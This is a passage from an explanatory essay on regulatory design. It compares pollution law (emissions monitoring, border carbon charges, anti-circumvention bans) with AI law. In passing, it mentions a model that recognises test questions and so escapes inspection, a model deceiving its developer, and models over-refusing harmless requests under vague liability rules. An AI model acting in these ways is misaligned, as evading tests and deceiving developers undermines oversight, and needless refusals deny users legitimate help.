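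The benefits still seem to exceed the costs. In iron and steel, the estimated benefits from cleaner air were €932 million a year and the investment cost €90 million. The bigger difficulty is the amount of work involved. By 2020 the Commission had adopted conclusions on the best techniques for 17 groups of activities, and the deadline for plants had arrived for only the first eight. A 2024 revision widened the directive, but Linklaters, a law firm, reports that many member states missed the July 2026 deadline for writing it into national law. The Commission has also proposed simplifying the rules on industrial emissions, which it expects to save companies €170 million a year (*Environmental omnibus package*, factsheet, 2025).

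The United States tried the same idea on one industry. Paper mills that bleached pulp with chlorine produced chloroform and traces of dioxin, which they could release into the air or water. In 1998 the EPA issued air and water limits together in the Cluster Rule, so that mills could plan one set of changes for both. *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2015) compared about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009. The table shows the change at mills that faced both limits, relative to pulp mills that faced neither. Where there are two figures, they come from two statistical models.

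| Pollutant | EPA's prediction | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroform to air | −99% | −99% |
| Chloroform to water | −99% | −96% |
| Toxic air pollutants | −59% | −17% to −30% |
| Vapours that help to form smog | −49% | −36% to −58% |
| Particulates | −37% | No clear change |

Chloroform releases into both air and water fell because mills used less chlorine and so made less chloroform. Gray and Shadbegian also found that mills with unexpectedly low chloroform releases into the air tended to have unexpectedly low releases into the water. If mills had been moving chloroform from one to the other, low releases into one would have tended to accompany high releases into the other.

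The rule did not cause all of the fall, much of which came in the 1990s, before the limits took effect. By 1991, 36 states had their own dioxin standards, and some mills may have acted early because they knew a federal rule was coming. The rule was also slow. The EPA agreed to regulate dioxin in a 1988 legal settlement, issued the final rule ten years later and applied the air limits from 2001. Over that period, the number of mills affected fell from 300 to 155. Compliance seems to have cost fairly little, but nobody can observe what separate rules would have cost.

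The closest equivalent in AI law is the EU's conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which will cover accuracy, bias and security together. This should make it harder for a provider to do better on one by doing worse on another. The assessment doesn't cover the distress of people who label training data, and it isn't designed to detect over-refusal.

AI developers can sometimes avoid producing the harm, as the paper mills did. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model knew little about the subject, and further training on the missing material restored the knowledge only slowly. However, a biologist with a legitimate question also gets less help from a model filtered this way.

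### Charges at the border

Europe's carbon price makes European steel more expensive but not foreign steel. A border charge makes the importer pay roughly what a European producer would have paid for the same emissions. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has covered imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other goods since January 2026. Importers are due to start buying certificates for them in February 2027, so there is no useful record yet of how well the charge works.

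In the earlier steel example, a carbon price of €80 a tonne added €160 to a tonne of European steel, while shipping added €60 to a tonne of foreign steel, so builders imported it. A border charge of €160 would make European steel cheaper again. But suppose the foreign steelmaker also owns a clean mill that releases only half a tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. It can send the clean steel to Europe, where the charge is €40 and shipping brings the added cost to €100, and run its dirty mill harder to supply its customers at home. Builders switch back to imports, and the world's emissions are the same as they would be without the charge.

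A border charge also does not help European companies that sell abroad, so governments have kept some free allowances. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026) reports a provisional agreement in November to give roughly 121 million of them to industries at risk of leakage.

The main administrative cost of a carbon border charge is finding out how much carbon a foreign factory released. In 2025 the EU exempted companies that import less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year. The Commission estimated that this would exempt about 90% of importers and still cover about 99% of the emissions. Such an exemption leaves out little of the harm when a few companies cause nearly all of it, as long as officials check which companies those are. The scrubber exception for ships went wrong because the ships that burned the most fuel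 had the most reason to use it.

The AI Act gives foreign and European providers the same duties if people in the EU use their systems' output, so it needs no import charge to treat them alike. These duties are harder to enforce than a charge on steel, which customs officers can hold at a port until the importer pays. Two large foreign pornography sites, for example, ignored the US age-check laws. A rule for foreign AI services is therefore only as strong as the authority's power over something they need in the country, such as an app store, a payment company or business customers.

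### Inspections without a timetable

Running air monitors on random days instead of every sixth day would stop local governments from planning around the schedule, and it would need no extra readings. Random checks would still miss some violations. If a company breaks a rule on 5% of days, an inspector who visits on 12 random days a year has a 46% chance of seeing at least one violation, while an inspector whose visits the company can predict may never see one.

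In the best test of random inspection, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the inspection rate at a random group of factories, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's staff already knew which factories to suspect, and the random visits found fewer of the worst offenders than visits the staff chose.

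In an earlier experiment in the same state, the four economists changed how private auditors worked. Factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the limit when it was above it. The economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. Together, the two experiments suggest that choosing examiners at random is more useful than choosing at random whom they examine. This is relevant to American proposals to have private verifiers examine AI models.

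The EU's general law on product checks allows national authorities to inspect without notice and to buy samples under a false identity. The AI Act lets them use these powers remotely. An official could therefore question a chatbot as an ordinary customer would, at almost no cost. Such checks would help with companies that change a system after its assessment, but not with a model that can recognise a test question.

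### Missing data that costs money

Local agencies that run air monitors can lose up to a quarter of their scheduled readings without penalty. The US acid rain programme is much stricter. It caps sulphur dioxide from power stations and makes companies hand over an allowance for each ton emitted. Instruments in the chimney measure emissions continuously, and if one fails, the company must fill the gap with a substitute figure.

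The figure that fills a gap in the readings depends partly on how reliable the instrument has been. For a short gap in a good record, the company uses the average of the hours before and after. If the instrument has worked for 80% to 90% of operating hours, the substitute is the highest reading from the last 720 valid hours, according to the federal regulations on eCFR. Below 80%, it is the highest level the plant could produce.

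Suppose a plant normally emits one ton an hour and could emit at most four. If its instrument is available less than 80% of the time and fails for 100 hours, the company has to surrender 400 allowances instead of about 100. Switching off the instrument to hide a day of high emissions would cost the company far more than reporting them.

In the spring of 1996, early in the programme, companies substituted data less than 3% of the time, according to *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data*. From 2015 to 2019, they did so for only 0.6% of hourly readings from power plants, and about 42% of those substitutes came from the harshest methods (EPA, 2021). In 2020 the median instrument was available for more than 99.5% of operating hours, according to a companion analysis by EPA (2021). Better equipment may explain some of this, and there is no comparison group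 without the penalty to separate the two effects. But the penalty clearly gives companies a reason to avoid missing data, and it applies without proof that anyone meant to hide anything.

The EU's border charge uses the same idea. An importer that can't document a factory's emissions has to use a default figure with a mark-up.

No AI law goes this far. The AI Act comes closest by presuming that a model above the compute threshold carries systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise. Under New York City's hiring law, an employer benefits from publishing nothing, because the city must first discover that the employer uses a hiring tool. The city could instead require every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed explanation of why it needs none, and treat silence as a violation.

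Harsh defaults also penalize companies that miss a test through no fault of their own. In April 2020, the EPA temporarily relaxed the rules for power plants whose quality tests COVID-19 had delayed, according to EPA's *Emission Monitoring Regulatory Actions*. The problem would be worse for AI, because a power company can buy a reliable instrument, but nobody has a good test for some AI dangers. A law that counted every missing test as a failure would then block all models, including safe ones.

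### Duties on the whole company

If a rule covers only one factory, its owner can run another factory harder, as US manufacturers did. A duty on the whole company prevents this.

Congress partly guarded against this kind of shifting in the acid rain law. The first phase, from 1995, covered only some generating units, so a power company could have complied by moving generation to units outside the programme. The law therefore required a company that planned to use a covered unit less than in the past to identify where the replacement power would come from, and either bring the replacement unit into the programme or give up allowances.

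Company-level duties can lead owners to sell the source of the harm instead of reducing it. Duchin, Gao and Xu studied sales of polluting US plants and found that companies under environmental pressure tended to sell them to buyers under less pressure, who often already had business ties with the seller. The sellers looked cleaner, but pollution at the plants did not fall after the sale.

California and New York use a company's revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company can't avoid those duties by putting its strongest model into a small subsidiary. But it could license the model to an independent start-up, much as the owners of polluting plants sold them. Both laws are also only partly company-level, because their main duties concern frontier models and don't cover harm from the same company's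 smaller models.

A rule that covers everything a company does costs more to follow than a narrower rule, particularly if the company makes many harmless products. Limiting the duties to a few large developers lowers the total cost, but a small developer with a dangerous model then has few duties.

### Counting incidents

Most AI rules measure what companies do to prevent harm. Incident reports record harm that has happened or nearly happened, so they can reveal harm that has moved to an unexpected place. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

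How much of this advantage remains depends on the definitions. For most of its categories, California requires that somebody has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has materialised. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Fake nude images and unfair rejections of job applicants fall far outside this range. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face probably does too, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

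Broader definitions cover more harm but produce figures that are harder to interpret. Suppose one company has 50 incidents and reports 40, while another has 100 and reports 10. The first looks four times as dangerous, although it had half as many incidents. Changing a definition can also affect the figures far more than anything else does. After one such change, recorded pollution in the US register of toxic releases rose sixfold in one year.

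A company will report less if reports lead to fines. Aviation has addressed this since the 1970s by usually letting pilots avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation. A regulator could similarly punish AI companies much more severely for hiding an incident than for having one. The drawback is that some careless companies would be punished too lightly.

Another approach relies on the people who were harmed to identify the harm. The 2024 revision of the EU's industrial emissions law gives people whose health has suffered a right to claim compensation from companies that break the law, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Industrial Emissions Directive*. This right doesn't cover harm that a company moves elsewhere by lawful means.

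### Clauses against getting round the rule

Lawmakers can also ban circumvention itself. The EU's Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest platforms, forbids companies to split up a service to stay below the law's size thresholds. It also bars them from undermining their duties through contracts, technical measures or interface design. The clause has little enforcement record so far. The first two fines under the act, against Apple and Meta in April 2025, were for breaking specific duties rather than for circumvention.

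Pollution law has a longer history of such bans. Most are narrow, and they work best against tricks that lawmakers already know about. In the 1970s, many US power companies built taller chimneys, which improved the readings nearby but spread the sulphur over a much larger area. In 1977 Congress stopped companies from counting excessive height towards compliance, but it didn't cap the sulphur itself until 1990, so lakes far downwind went on receiving acid rain. The ban on devices that defeat emissions tests gave American prosecutors a clear case against Volkswagen, but only after the cars had been on the road for about six years.

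The AI Act has no general clause like the one in the Digital Markets Act. Yew and colleagues recommend using an amendment or the technical standards to clarify that adding a token human reviewer, or a layer of ordinary software, does not take a system outside the Act. Companies that follow the standards are presumed to comply, so many will read them closely. The standards could also specify how to count compute when training runs on scattered machines. Yew and colleagues mention the more drastic option of extending the Act to all software, but concede that it may lack public support.

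A general ban on avoidance makes lawful choices risky. A developer may train a small model because it is cheap to run or because it stays below the EU's threshold, and outsiders can't tell which. Officials will rarely win if they have to prove the purpose, but if they can act on the effect alone, a company can't know in advance whether it is complying. Requiring the few developers near a threshold to explain their choice, without presuming guilt, might be a reasonable compromise.

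### Thresholds that officials can change

A fixed threshold goes out of date, so some laws let officials revise it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the 10^25 compute threshold by a delegated act, which Parliament or the member states can block but don't have to negotiate line by line. In California, only the legislature can change the law's definitions, though the Department of Technology has to review them every year from 2027.

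Air quality law shows that regular review of a rule can work, though slowly. Congress told the EPA to review its limits every five years, and the agency has often been late. It set the annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, and lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. The power to change limits can also be used to weaken them. In November 2025, under a new administration, the EPA asked a court to strike down the 2024 cut.

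Frequent changes to a compute threshold make planning harder, because a developer may spend months preparing a training run without knowing which duties will apply when it ends. A long notice period solves that problem but gives companies time to settle just under the new threshold. Updating the threshold also doesn't address harm that compute doesn't track.

### A simulated regulator

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) uses a computer simulation to compare several of these designs. In each run, 80 companies choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to breaking it openly. Over 240 rounds, they learn which strategies are profitable and copy successful competitors. All the parameters are invented, so the results illustrate how the designs could interact but can't be used to estimate the size of any real effect.

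| Rule | Companies just inside the legal limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise, with officials adjusting the limit and the number of audits | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| The same, plus random audits and a check on actual harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

Updating the limit and the number of audits reduced harm only slightly, because many companies moved to the edge of the new limit. Adding random audits and the check on harm reduced it much more, without increasing the expected number of audits. In a smaller set of runs, removing only the random element raised harm from 0.177 to 0.179, while removing only the check on harm raised it to 0.197, so most of the improvement came from that check.

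Companies still chose strategies at or over the edge of the law 80% of the time, compared with 87% under the precise and fixed rule. Total harm fell, but use of the strategy most like displacement, which satisfies the rule's wording through a loophole and keeps the profitable harm, rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.6%.

The check on harm works in the simulation because the regulator receives a signal, though a noisy and partly delayed one, of how much harm companies cause. Displaced harm often gives no such signal, and He acknowledges that the advantage depends on regulators being able to observe the harmful conduct. For AI, the result therefore supports measuring over-refusal or labellers' distress before relying on a rule that reacts to them.

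In the model, the vague rule caused about as little harm as the most elaborate one, largely because the model assumes that companies learn and copy each other more slowly when they can't see exactly where the limit is. The model leaves out courts, lobbying and differences in legal advice, where vague rules cause most of their problems.

### When a narrow rule is good enough

Vague rules can also displace harm. If a law made developers liable for any "dangerous" answer without defining the word, their safest course would be to have their models refuse many harmless requests too. A company with a large legal department can cope with an unclear duty better than a start-up. A precise rule about one harm is at least easier to understand and enforce.

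Broad rules also take up more of officials' time. When the EU designed its industrial permits, it considered including cattle farms, which release a lot of ammonia, and decided that the paperwork would be out of proportion. An AI regulator with a few dozen technical staff faces the same choice, because if it has to examine every possible harm from every model, it may not examine any of them well.

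Yew and colleagues want many of the AI Act's gaps closed, but they accept that loopholes can sometimes produce innovations that benefit society. A company looking for a way around a costly rule may find a cheaper method that does no harm. A broad rule would ban that method along with the harmful ones.

For many harms, a narrow rule with some displacement is better than no rule. By the net-harm condition, a rule that moves half of the harm and prevents the rest still helps if each unit moved does less than twice as much damage in its new place. But the reduction must also be worth more than the cost of complying, so a narrow rule can reduce net harm and still not be worthwhile.

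The choice is often between a narrow rule now and a broad one later. Suppose a narrow rule would remove 100 units of harm a year where it applies, but 40 of them would reappear elsewhere, for a net reduction of 60. A broad rule would remove all 100 but take two more years to write. Waiting for it would forgo 120 units of reduction, and because it would then remove only 40 more units a year than the narrow rule, it would need three years in force to catch up. If complying with the broad rule also cost society the equivalent of an extra 40 units a year, it would never catch up.

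If each unit did three times as much damage in its new place, the 40 units would count as 120, so the narrow rule would make things worse by 20 a year and waiting would be right. Moved harm is most likely to be this much worse when it reaches people with less protection, such as teenagers who leave a supervised chatbot for an unsupervised one. When harm moves between large companies with similar safeguards, the narrow rule will probably still help.

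Extending a safety rule to more companies doesn't always cost more. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, suitable minimum safety standards for both the company that makes an AI model and the company that adapts it raised both companies' profits.

Passing the narrow rule first and widening it later can be hard, because companies invest in whatever the first rule allows and then resist a wider one, as shipowners with scrubbers have done. Lawmakers can weaken the companies' case against widening by committing from the start to review the excluded harms on a fixed date. The EU's revised industrial law does this for cattle. The Commission must review the law every five years from 2028, and must also assess how best to deal with emissions from cattle farms.
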